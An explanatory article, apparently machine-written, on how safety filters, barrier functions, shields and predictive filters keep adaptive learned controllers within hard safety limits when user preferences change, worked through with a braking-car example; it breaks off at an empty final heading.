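# Human oversight of controllers that adapt to changing preferences under hard safety limits

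## What is an adaptive controller, and what does a hard safety guarantee promise?

A controller is the part of a system that chooses the system's next action from its current state. A thermostat is a simple example. Driver-assistance software, the program that moves a robot arm and the dosing algorithm in an insulin pump are controllers that work under harder conditions. A controller is learned if data or feedback shaped it, and adaptive if its behaviour keeps changing in use, for instance because its user has come to want a gentler ride or a faster arm. Machines like these can injure people, so engineers also specify states that the machine must not enter, whatever the user prefers, and in some cases they prove that it never will. Human oversight therefore covers both the user's preferences and the safety limits. Whether a proof about the limits still holds after the preferences change depends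 on exactly what it guarantees.

### The parts of the problem

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers describe a control system in much the same terms. The state is the set of quantities that matter for what happens next, and the action is whatever the controller can set. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the action, w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and k counts time steps. The policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error, each step earns a reward and the program looks for the policy with the largest total reward. Constraints on states and actions are conditions separate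 from this objective.

Engineers use learning when they only partly know the dynamics, the objective or the constraints, but learning does not itself provide a guarantee. Schoellig and colleagues, in their overview of methods, list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics, as "none intrinsic".

For example, a car might be 13 m from a stationary obstacle and travelling at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its state consists of the gap and the speed. Its action is to accelerate or brake, with a maximum braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s². The safety limit is a clearance of 2 m, so the failure set contains every state with a smaller gap. At full braking the car needs v/b = 10/5 = 2 seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2 = 5 m/s, so it covers v²/(2b) = 10 m. The margin is the gap minus the stopping distance and the clearance, which is 13 −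 10 − 2 = 1 m.

At 10 m/s the car covers that metre in a tenth of a second. If it brakes any later, it will end up too close to the obstacle, although nothing will look wrong for more than a second. A car at the same speed with a gap of 11.5 m is far outside the failure set but can no longer avoid it, since full braking will leave the car 1.5 m from the obstacle. A guarantee therefore has to rest on the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system out of the failure set for ever. For the car, these are the states in which the gap minus v²/2b is at least 2 m. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest such set to decide which actions should pass a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action.

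The safe set still leaves the controller many ways to drive, and it uses preferences to choose among them. A preference is usually written as a vector of weights, one for each objective, and the controller picks the behaviour with the highest weighted sum. *Preference Adaptation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) describes a household delivery robot that trades off safety, privacy and travel time. For each objective, a path scores 10 minus a penalty (a segment full of obstacles adds 1 to the safety penalty, a clear one 0.1), and the robot takes the path with the highest total U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃. When the user has urgent work to finish, privacy matters more and the weights shift. The scheme is compact and easy to update, but it puts collisions in the same sum as travel time, so the robot can choose a riskier path if that path saves enough time.

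### Four promises

People who call a controller "safe" may mean any of four things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes constraints that hold with certainty, constraints that hold with some stated probability, and constraints that a penalty only encourages the controller to meet. The fourth, popularized by reinforcement learning, is a limit on average cost.

| Promise | Condition for the car | What a single drive may contain |
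|---|---|---|
| Never enter the failure set | The gap stays at 2 m or more with probability 1 | No violation |
| Avoid it with high probability | The gap stays at 2 m or more for the whole drive with probability at least 1 − δ | A violation of any severity, in at most a share δ of drives |
| Keep expected cost under a budget | Total cost of violations, averaged over all drives, stays below the budget | Any number of violations, if other drives offset them |
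| Penalise danger in the reward | None | Whatever scores best |

Strictly speaking, a guarantee is hard only if it promises that the controller will never break the safety limit, which Oh and colleagues call categorical avoidance. Even then, the proof applies only if the car starts inside the safe set, the brakes deliver their 5 m/s², and the sensors measure the gap correctly.

The high-probability promise in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) is that the state remains in a chosen set over the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, a fleet that makes 10,000 approaches may violate the clearance in about 100 of them. The promise needs to cover the entire run because a controller with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, independent of the other steps, fails in about 63% of 1,000-step runs.

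The budget on average cost is part of the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models sequential choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example of what this allows. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in each of 10 others has an average cost of 10. It complies with a budget of 25, even though the cost in one run in ten is four times the budget.

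Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect by training policies with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. They ran each policy 100 times and averaged the cost of the worst ten runs. These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their results are evidence of poor compliance more than of a weak guarantee. A clearer example is the algorithm called constrained policy optimisation, whose average cost on one task was 19, within the budget of 25, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Stronger constraints did not help on that task, because the policies stopped earning reward before their worst runs came within budget. On some simulated walking and running tasks, however, several methods found policies that were both safe and productive.

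*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses Boole's inequality to show that the chance of ever entering the failure set is at most the expected number of steps spent there. A budget of 0.01 expected steps therefore caps the chance of failure at 1%, but a budget of 25 gives no useful cap, because no probability exceeds 1. A low chance of failure does not guarantee a low expected number of steps in the failure set. Suppose the car breaks the clearance in one drive out of a hundred and then stays there for 100 steps. Its chance of failure is 1%, but its expected cost is 1, so a budget of 0.01 would reject it. The limit on the average is equivalent to the categorical promise only when the budget is exactly zero.

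The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees a bound on average cost, with high probability over the randomness of training. It gives no assurance about any individual run. Guarantees also differ in when they apply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that are safe during learning from those that are safe only once learning has converged. An adaptive controller keeps learning while people use it, so a guarantee that applies only after convergence may never take effect.

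### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose the car can approach the obstacle fast or slowly. The fast approach has a value of 10 to the user and an expected harm of 5; the slow one has a value of 4 and no harm. The controller puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, so the fast approach scores 10w − 5(1 − w) = 15w − 5 and the slow one scores 4w. The fast approach scores higher once w exceeds 5/11, or about 0.455. At w = 0.45 the controller chooses the slow approach (1.80 against 1.75), and at w = 0.46 it chooses the fast one (1.90 against 1.84). A user can therefore make the controller accept the harm by moving a comfort setting by 0.01, without anyone having decided that the harm is acceptable.

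The threshold can also change while the weights stay the same, so a weight that kept the car slow yesterday might not do so today. If the user is late and the fast approach is worth 20, the threshold is 5/21, or about 0.24.

Experiments show that such thresholds can be sharp. In one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies that heavily violated the constraint, and a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to squat, they found that a penalty with the right weight could match their constrained method, but that weight was "very task-dependent" and they knew no way to pick it in advance.

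The best measurement of the effect comes from heating and cooling, where the requirement is a comfort band rather than a safety limit. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, ran the same simulated controller with the band as a strict constraint and as a penalty. The two behaved alike as long as the penalty weight exceeded the shadow price, which is the extra energy and carbon needed to meet the requirement slightly more fully. With a lower weight, the controller gave up comfort to save energy. The shadow price differed between buildings. A weight that was marginally the best choice on the 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than the strict constraint on 48 unseen buildings, and 11.6% worse in the climate of Phoenix. A weight far above every shadow price would have been safe, but the controller would then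 have behaved just as it did under the strict constraint.

There may be no penalty weight that reproduces a hard limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove this with a small example. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a weighted penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x. This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range, and no c yields π/6. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of the objective. Ramirez and colleagues also object that lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision. This accountability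 problem matters at least as much for oversight.

Penalties are sometimes preferable to strict constraints. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty performed up to 28% better when the evaluation valued comfort at less than it cost to provide. A strict constraint also needs a fallback rule for when no action can satisfy it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, although they require accurate models and cause some excess caution. It recommends soft limits where the system can recover or where the constraint really expresses a preference.

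Caution can itself be such a preference. In *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Prabhakar and Billard (2022) argue that people differ in how much risk they tolerate from a robot and that their tolerance grows with trust. They propose adding a personal safety filter to the baseline one. A nervous passenger could then ask for 4 m of clearance and later accept 3 m, while the 2 m limit does not change.

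### Who oversees the controller, and how

The passenger cannot be allowed to trade away the safety limit, because other people depend on it. The user is the person whose preferences the controller serves. The operator supervises or steers the machine while it runs. The safety engineer defines the failure set, usually for the manufacturer, and is responsible for the proof. The bystander, such as a pedestrian beside the obstacle, controls nothing and may suffer most of the harm. One person can be both user and operator, as a driver is, but when a small child uses an insulin pump, the parents operate it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also notes that the person operating a system may be an ordinary user with no oversight role.

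These people can specify preferences or limits before the controller runs, revise them later, or overrule the controller by replacing a single action as it happens. The software can also overrule a person, as when it brakes despite the driver's pedal input.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human correction by timing, into categories that roughly match these acts. Anticipatory correction fixes the space of permitted behaviour beforehand, asynchronous correction reviews past behaviour and adjusts the future, and synchronous correction intervenes in real time. Only synchronous correction can change a decision while it is being made. Emergency braking, one of the paper's examples, happens too fast for a human to correct, though a human can set its trigger distance in advance. The braking car has a tenth of a second to spare. If the software had to wait for the driver's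 approval, that time would run out before the driver understood the question, so people must exercise any control over this manoeuvre in advance.

### Three kinds of change

What people change matters as much as when they change it. If the user raises the weight on speed, the stopping distance stays at 10 m, the margin stays at 1 m and the safe set does not change. If the safety engineer raises the required clearance from 2 m to 4 m, the margin becomes 13 − 10 − 4 = −1 m. The car is now outside the safe set, even though it has not moved, and even full braking cannot preserve the required clearance. If the clearance stays at 2 m but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m and the true margin is −1.5 m, while a controller still set for a dry road computes a margin of +1 m.

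A theorem may cover only one of these changes. Oh and colleagues need to compute their safety filter only once for any number of learned tasks, provided the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. Their result therefore covers new preferences, but not wet roads, which change the dynamics, or new clearances, which change the failure set. Li and colleagues handle changes in the surroundings and changes in preference in separate layers of software, but safety is one of their weights, so a new preference can also change how close the robot goes to obstacles. Changes can also happen together. A driver who hitches a trailer to the car may intend only to run a different errand, but the trailer also lengthens the stopping distance.

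## How can unsafe actions be blocked whatever the controller has learned to want?

A safety filter can keep the car out of its failure set without any information about the controller's goal, as long as the road, the brakes and the required clearance stay the same. The filter sits between the controller and the car. At every time step, it predicts where the controller's proposed action would lead, then either passes that action on or sends the car a different one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that the same filter could overrule a learning algorithm or a student driver.

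### From the failure set to a substitute action

To build a filter, engineers first describe the failure set with a function g(x) that is negative inside the set and zero or positive everywhere else. For the car, g is the gap minus the required clearance of 2 m, so it starts at 11 m. Failure can become unavoidable while g is still positive, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

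The engineers therefore compute the safe set. For each state x, they work out V(x), the smallest value g will ever take if the car does the best it can from then on. At 13 m and 10 m/s, the car's best option is to brake fully. It then stops 3 m from the obstacle, so V is 1 m, the same margin as before. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more.

The remaining steps happen while the car is moving. Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds. It predicts the speed and gap that each proposed action would produce, and computes the margin at those values.

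| Proposed action | Speed after 0.1 s | Gap after 0.1 s | Margin after 0.1 s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 11.99 m | −0.41 m | Block |
| Coast | 10 m/s | 12 m | 0 m | Pass |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.5 m/s | 12.025 m | 1 m | Pass |

This calculation does not use the weights on speed and comfort, so it would give the same answers for a controller that slightly favours speed as for one that optimises only for speed.

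After blocking the acceleration, the filter has to substitute another action, and anything from coasting to full braking would keep the car in the safe set. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it passes every action that keeps the system in the largest safe set and replaces all others. Their definition doesn't specify which safe action to substitute, and the main constructions differ in which one they use.

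### Why the value is a minimum and not a sum

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compute V from the safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}

Here u is an action and f(x,u) is the state that follows it. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the value of the next state. In this equation, the maximum gives the best future margin to the failure set that any action can achieve, and the minimum gives the smaller of that margin and the present one. The car's present margin is 11 m and its best future margin is 1 m, so V is 1 m.

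Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but whether a controller stays within a safety limit depends on its smallest margin at any moment. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) sets out to resolve this mismatch. Suppose that the margin g is 11, 8, 5 and −1 m at four successive moments of one approach, and 5, 3, 2 and 1 m in another. The sums are 23 and 11, so adding up the margins favours the first approach, even though it breaks the limit. Comparing the smallest values, −1 and 1, correctly favours the second.

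The standard way to solve the equation is to divide the state space into a grid, set V equal to g at every point, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. Low values spread backwards from the failure set, one time step per round. This method, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives close to the largest safe set, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the car's gap and speed need 10,000 points. A more realistic car model with eight variables would need 10¹⁶.

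Larger systems therefore rely on neural networks that learn V from experience. The equation as it stands is awkward to learn, because it has false solutions. If g never falls below −100, then V = −100 in every state satisfies it too. The remedy is to include a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that, without disturbances, reads

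V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}

The discounted equation has only one solution, but it mixes some of the present margin into the value. Even with full braking, the car at 10 m/s with a gap of 11.5 m will end up with 0.5 m less than its required clearance. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, its discounted value is about +0.19, so a filter would wrongly count it as safe. With γ = 0.999, the value is −0.43, which correctly marks it as unsafe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* presents a discounted equation that keeps the boundary of the safe set correct, and its numerical solutions agree closely with those from a grid. A learned V may still be unreliable, because the network adds errors of its own.

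### Switching at the last moment

The simplest filter, which Oh, Lidard and colleagues call a last-resort filter, leaves the controller alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands over completely to a fallback policy that maximises V. All the heavy computation happens in advance, so in use the filter only looks up a value.

The textbook rule switches when V at the current state reaches zero, which is too late for a machine that acts in steps. The car's V is 1 m, so the rule would let it accelerate, and a tenth of a second later the margin would be −0.41 m. The filter therefore has to test the state that the action leads to, as in the table above, or keep some margin in reserve.

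Even then the ride can be jerky. Suppose the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² at every step, and the fallback is full braking. The filter brakes fully for 0.6 seconds, which keeps the margin at 1 m while the speed falls to 7 m/s. At that speed, 0.1 seconds of acceleration would leave a margin of 6 mm, so the filter allows it. The car speeds up to 7.2 m/s, and then the filter brakes fully until the car stops. The car never breaks its limit, but it briefly accelerates during an emergency stop. Rao and colleagues trace such jitter to controllers that ignore safety and keep pushing against the boundary. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists rules for returning control among the requirements of a switching filter, along with enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

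### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. It is a function h(x) that measures the margin to the edge of a safe set, and the filter limits how much of that margin one step may use up:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state), with α above 0 and at most 1

Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the controller's proposal. For the car, V can serve as h. With α = 0.5, the margin can shrink by at most half at each step, so after 0.1 seconds it must be at least 0.5 m. Coasting would bring it to zero, and the mildest action that complies is braking at about 2.5 m/s². If the controller keeps proposing to accelerate, the filter brakes at about 3.7 m/s² in the next step, then 4.3 m/s², approaching 5 m/s² as the margin falls to 0.25 m, 0.125 m and so on. The margin never reaches zero, and the throttle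 never comes back on partway through the braking.

The drawback of the halving rule is that it intervenes sooner than a last-resort filter, which would let the car coast for that first tenth of a second. How much sooner depends on α. With α = 1 the filter turns the proposed acceleration into coasting, and with α = 0.1 it brakes at 4.5 m/s² immediately. Since the margin stays at or above zero for every permitted α, engineers can adjust how the filter intervenes without weakening the safety guarantee.

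*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) works out this kind of condition for continuous time. Older barrier methods did not let the margin shrink at all. Under that rule the car could not coast towards an obstacle 100 m away, because coasting always uses up margin and only full braking preserves it. The new condition lets the margin shrink quickly deep inside the safe set and ever more slowly near its edge. The paper applies this to adaptive cruise control, where the driver's chosen speed may conflict with a safe distance from the car in front. The optimisation treats the distance as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, so the car gives up the chosen speed when it cannot meet both.

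If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force does, each correction in continuous time is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a valid h is harder. For the car, h has to account for the limits of the brakes, which the gap minus 2 m does not do. At a steady 10 m/s the car covers 1 m per step, so with that h the halving rule would not intervene until the gap was down to about 4 m, and by then the car needs 10 m to stop. For complicated machines, engineers usually settle for an h that covers only part of the largest safe set, so the filter also rules out some safe states.

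### Computing a shield from a rule

Some safety limits concern sequences of events. For example, the water level doesn't show whether a valve has stayed open for three seconds. Engineers write such limits in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) turn a temporal-logic rule into a filter they call a shield.

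In the example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The controller's task is to save energy, but it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The computation translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks whether the rule still holds. A second automaton roughly describes how the water level can change. Together they form a game with 602 states, in which an opponent picks any water level the description allows and the controller picks the valve setting. An algorithm works backwards from the losing states to find every state from which the controller can win whatever the opponent does. These winning states are the safe set,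 and the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in that set.

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres if nobody is drawing any off. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds and users could take 3 litres in that time.

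A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the controller's choice when that choice is unsafe. If the shield replaces unsafe actions during training, the controller may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the controller for each blocked action, or crediting the blocked action with the reward its replacement earned. Penalties do not guarantee that the trained policy avoids unsafe actions, and crediting blocked actions can make an unsafe action part of the best policy. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall with a shield, while the same learner without one was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

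Computing the shields for that car took 2 seconds, and computing the one for the tank took less than 1 second. The computation is fast because the description of the surroundings is coarse, but coarseness also makes a shield cautious. Suppose that a shield for the braking car divides the state into cells 1 m long and 1 m/s wide. At 13 m and 10 m/s, the car is in a cell that also includes 13 m and 11 m/s. At 11 m/s it needs 12.1 m to stop, so the margin is −1.1 m and the shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. It would therefore have made the car slow down earlier. If the real machine does something that the description rules out, the game in the proof counts as won by the controller, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

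### Keeping a verified backup plan

A predictive filter checks at each step that the machine can still reach a safe state, so there is no need to compute a large safe set in advance. The engineers supply a model and a small terminal set of states in which they already know how to keep the machine safe. For the car, this can be the set of states in which it is standing still at least 2 m from the obstacle. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches for a sequence of actions that respects every limit, ends in the terminal set, and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed.

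If the controller proposes to coast, the filter finds a plan in which the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, brakes fully for 2 seconds, and stops exactly 2 m from the obstacle. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², even full braking afterwards would leave the car only 1.59 m from the obstacle, so the filter changes the action to coasting. The planning horizon has to be long enough to include the full stop, which takes 21 steps here. With a horizon of 10 steps, the filter would find no plan, even though the car is inside its safe set.

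The search can also fail one step after it succeeded. The algorithm then shortens the horizon so that it can still use the rest of the last successful plan, and when that runs out, it switches to the controller for the terminal set. This is guaranteed to work only if the model is exact. For models learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan and guarantee safety only with a chosen probability. In the later *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the filter works.

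Fixing the retreat manoeuvre in advance and simulating it takes less computation. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters in a simulated hallway. A robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor kept sweeping through, faster than the robot could move, and the only refuge on the way was a pocket in the wall. One filter, model predictive shielding, lets the controller act only if the robot could still retreat after one more time step. It left the controller in charge for 55.3% of the steps, and the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. A barrier function built from the same retreat did worse, at 28.8%. The third filter, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the controller could continue and still retreat safely afterwards, even if an immediate retreat would fail. It left the controller in charge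 for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached the goal.

The averages cover only five runs, but they show how much usefulness can vary between filters that use the same model and escape manoeuvre. Even with its extra search, gatekeeper took only 10.9 milliseconds per decision, or 1.3 when it simulated the possible switching times in parallel, the same as model predictive shielding. All three filters would be more restrictive with a poor escape manoeuvre, because each lets the controller act only if that manoeuvre would succeed, either straight away or, with gatekeeper, at some later point.

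| Construction | What engineers must supply | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-moment switching | The failure set, and a model or simulator | V for the whole state space, at a cost that grows exponentially on a grid | Look up a value |
| Control barrier function | A margin function that respects the machine's limits, and usually a model | Finding that function | Solve a small one-step optimisation |
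| Shield | A temporal-logic rule and a cautious finite description of the surroundings | Solve a game, in 2 seconds or less in the examples of Alshiekh and colleagues | Look up the permitted actions |
| Predictive filter | A model, a small terminal set and a controller for it | Little | Plan over the whole horizon, or simulate a fixed escape |

A filter that needs more computation also needs a faster computer, because an answer that arrives late is useless. *Physical AI* stresses that a filter must meet the machine's control deadlines, use recent measurements and have a fallback for when the optimisation fails. In the braking car, a measurement 0.1 seconds old overstates the gap by 1 m, which is the entire margin.

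### When the nearest safe action is a bad one

Barrier functions and predictive filters both pick the permitted action nearest to the proposal, which hides information from a controller that is still learning. Under the halving rule, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² whether the controller proposed to accelerate, to coast or to brake gently, so the controller cannot tell from the outcome which proposal was better. Rao and colleagues mention this problem, known as action aliasing, among their reasons for building safety into the policy itself. Their policy needs no separate filter, but its guarantee applies only once learning has converged, and in simulated tests it came close to zero violations but did not always reach zero. A filter suits an adaptive controller better because it works from the first step.

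The nearest safe action can also be a bad choice for a controller that has finished learning. It is reasonable for the car, since braking at 2.5 m/s² is a gentler version of braking at 5, but it may not be for a robot arm whose controller generates whole movements. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) uses flow-matching policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of motions. Such a policy has learned from demonstrations which movements get the job done. Suppose it is about to open a drawer and someone has left a wine glass in the way. Shifting the planned movement to the nearest one that misses the glass may produce a jerky path that also misses the drawer handle, since nothing like it occurred in the demonstrations.

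Another option is to discard the movement and draw new ones until one misses the glass. Each would be a natural movement, but this takes too long if safe ones are rare. CS-Pi combines the two methods. It draws a movement, shifts it to the nearest permitted one, adds fresh noise, and lets the unmodified policy refine the result again. It repeats this until the policy itself produces a movement that satisfies the constraint to within a small tolerance.

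The noise increases with the distance δ that the movement had to shift. The mixture gives the shifted movement a weight of k/(k + δ), where k is a constant, and gives the noise the rest. With k = 50, a shift of 5 keeps 91% of the movement, so the next draw will be similar. A shift of 50 keeps half, which leaves the policy more room to pass the obstacle on the other side.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested CS-Pi on a simulated arm that had to take a cube from a shelf while avoiding obstacles that were not in its demonstrations. CS-Pi completed 81.3% of 150 tasks without a collision, and the nearest-movement correction completed 55.3%. The correction collided in only 6% of the runs, so in most of its failures the arm avoided the obstacles but missed the cube. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and the correction in 8, but 20 trials are too few to show which is better. A barrier-based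 method called SafeDiffuser did about as well as CS-Pi in a simple two-dimensional task, but completed only 13.3% of the shelf tasks. Correcting movements directly therefore seems to reduce success most when the task requires precision.

CS-Pi does not provide a hard guarantee. Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that repeated draws will produce a safe movement. After a set number of attempts, the method has to execute either the last draw, which may be unsafe, or the nearest permitted movement, which has the drawbacks the method was meant to avoid. CS-Pi also checks only the movement the arm is about to make. That movement may touch nothing and still leave the arm with no safe way to continue, just as the car at 11.5 m has broken no limit but can no longer stop in time. To prevent this, the constraint would have to allow only movements that end inside a safe set, as a predictive filter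 requires of the last step of its plan.

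## Does the guarantee still hold when preferences change?

A perfect filter keeps the system in its safe set when the user's preferences change, because the permitted actions do not depend on the reward. That does not ensure the controller serves the user well. Oh and colleagues prove a theorem about both safety and performance, and its assumptions determine how far each part of the guarantee extends.

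### The separation theorem

The theorem compares two decision processes. One is the safety-critical Markov decision process, an ordinary Markov decision process with a failure set. Its solution is the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward among those that avoid the failure set forever with probability 1. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set.

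The filtered process has no separate safety condition. It is the same system with a perfect filter φ built in, so proposing action a in state s has the effects, and earns the reward, of the filter's output φ(s,a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s,a)) and r_φ(s,a) = r(s, φ(s,a))

A learning algorithm can work in this process without any information about the filter. If it selects acceleration and the filter makes the car coast instead, its data describe a car whose accelerator has no effect at that point.

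The theorem makes three claims about learning in the filtered process.

The system never leaves the safe set, whatever policies the algorithm tries. The proof is by induction. The system starts in the set, and the filter outputs only safe actions at every state in the set, so the next state is also in the set.

The filter does not change over time, so the filtered process has fixed dynamics and fixed, bounded rewards. An algorithm that converges on ordinary processes of this kind therefore also converges on the filtered one, as long as the algorithm's usual conditions hold, such as trying actions often enough.

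**Optimality.** The best policy for the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy for the original one. The proof uses the Bellman equation for reward, in which the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ × expected V(next state) }

In the safety-critical process, a ranges over the safe actions, while in the filtered process it ranges over all actions and the filter's output replaces each one. A perfect filter turns every action into a safe one and leaves safe actions alone, so its outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two equations therefore cover the same set of actions, and since γ is below 1, they share a single solution. If learning is imperfect, a policy within ε of the best in the filtered process is still within ε of the best safe policy.

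### What a new preference changes

The theorem is stated for a fixed reward, so applying it to changing preferences is an inference. A new preference replaces the reward r with r′. The safety proof doesn't use the reward and allows any sequence of policies, so it also covers a user who changes the weights mid-drive and the odd proposals a controller may make while relearning.

Convergence and optimality depend on a fixed reward. Just after a preference changes, the controller still has a policy for the old one. It can be expected to converge to an optimal policy again only if the new preference lasts long enough for the controller to learn it. If preferences change faster than that, the controller may stay safe throughout but never become optimal.

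If preferences change only slightly, keeping the old policy loses a limited amount of reward. If the new preference changes the reward of any single step by at most Δ, the total reward of any policy changes by at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). The old policy may lose that much while the best policy gains as much, so the old policy falls short by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, and if the reward changes by at most 0.05 per step, the old policy falls short by at most 10.

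The braking car can accommodate a wider range of preferences when it is further from the obstacle. Suppose it is 40 m away, travelling at the speed limit of 10 m/s, and must stop exactly 2 m short of the obstacle. A passenger who wants a gentle ride would prefer that it brake lightly all the way, while one in a hurry would prefer that it coast for as long as possible and then brake fully.

| | Gentle approach | Fast approach |
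|---|---|---|
| Coasting | None | 2.8 s |
| Braking | 1.3 m/s² for 7.6 s | 5 m/s² for 2 s |
| Time to stop | 7.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Time to stop if the filter assumes brakes half as strong | 7.6 s | 5.8 s |

A perfect filter passes every action in both approaches. If the gentle passenger is suddenly in a hurry, the car will keep taking 7.6 seconds until the controller relearns. If the hurried passenger suddenly wants a gentle ride, the car will keep braking at 5 m/s², and the filter will not soften the ride because hard braking is safe.

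### When the assumptions fail

The car must start inside the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that from any state outside it, no fixed policy can avoid the failure set with probability 1, and their definition of a perfect filter does not cover such states. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that also works in those states, by choosing the action with the smallest predicted violation. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep out of an area representing a person. In the episodes where a push forced the robot into that area under every method, their filter reduced the average depth of intrusion by about 40% compared with no filter, partly because the robot let itself fall away from the person.

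For the guarantee to hold, the dynamics and the failure set must stay the same whatever the user asks for. If a "sport" setting also changes how the brakes respond, or a comfort slider sets the required clearance, the engineers need a new filter, even though the user has only expressed a preference.

The guarantee also requires a perfect filter, but real filters can be too cautious or too permissive. Excess caution does not weaken the safety proof, which works for any safe set that the filter preserves. It does reduce optimality, because the filter blocks some safe actions. If the filter assumes that the brakes are half as strong as they are, the fast approach takes a second longer, but the gentle one takes the same time. An over-cautious filter may therefore make no difference for months, then slow the approach when the passenger starts to prefer the fast one.

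Zhang and colleagues measured how much reward the same humanoid lost when it walked with a safety filter. Two versions of a barrier filter based on a simplified model of the robot each kept 99.95% of episodes safe, and the robot earned 86% and 90% of its unfiltered reward. With FAITH, the robot was just as safe and earned 97%. Training may explain part of this difference, since only FAITH's walking policy had trained with its filter in place.

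If the filter is too permissive, the safety claim no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem does not guarantee their robot's safety.

### Tests of the theorem

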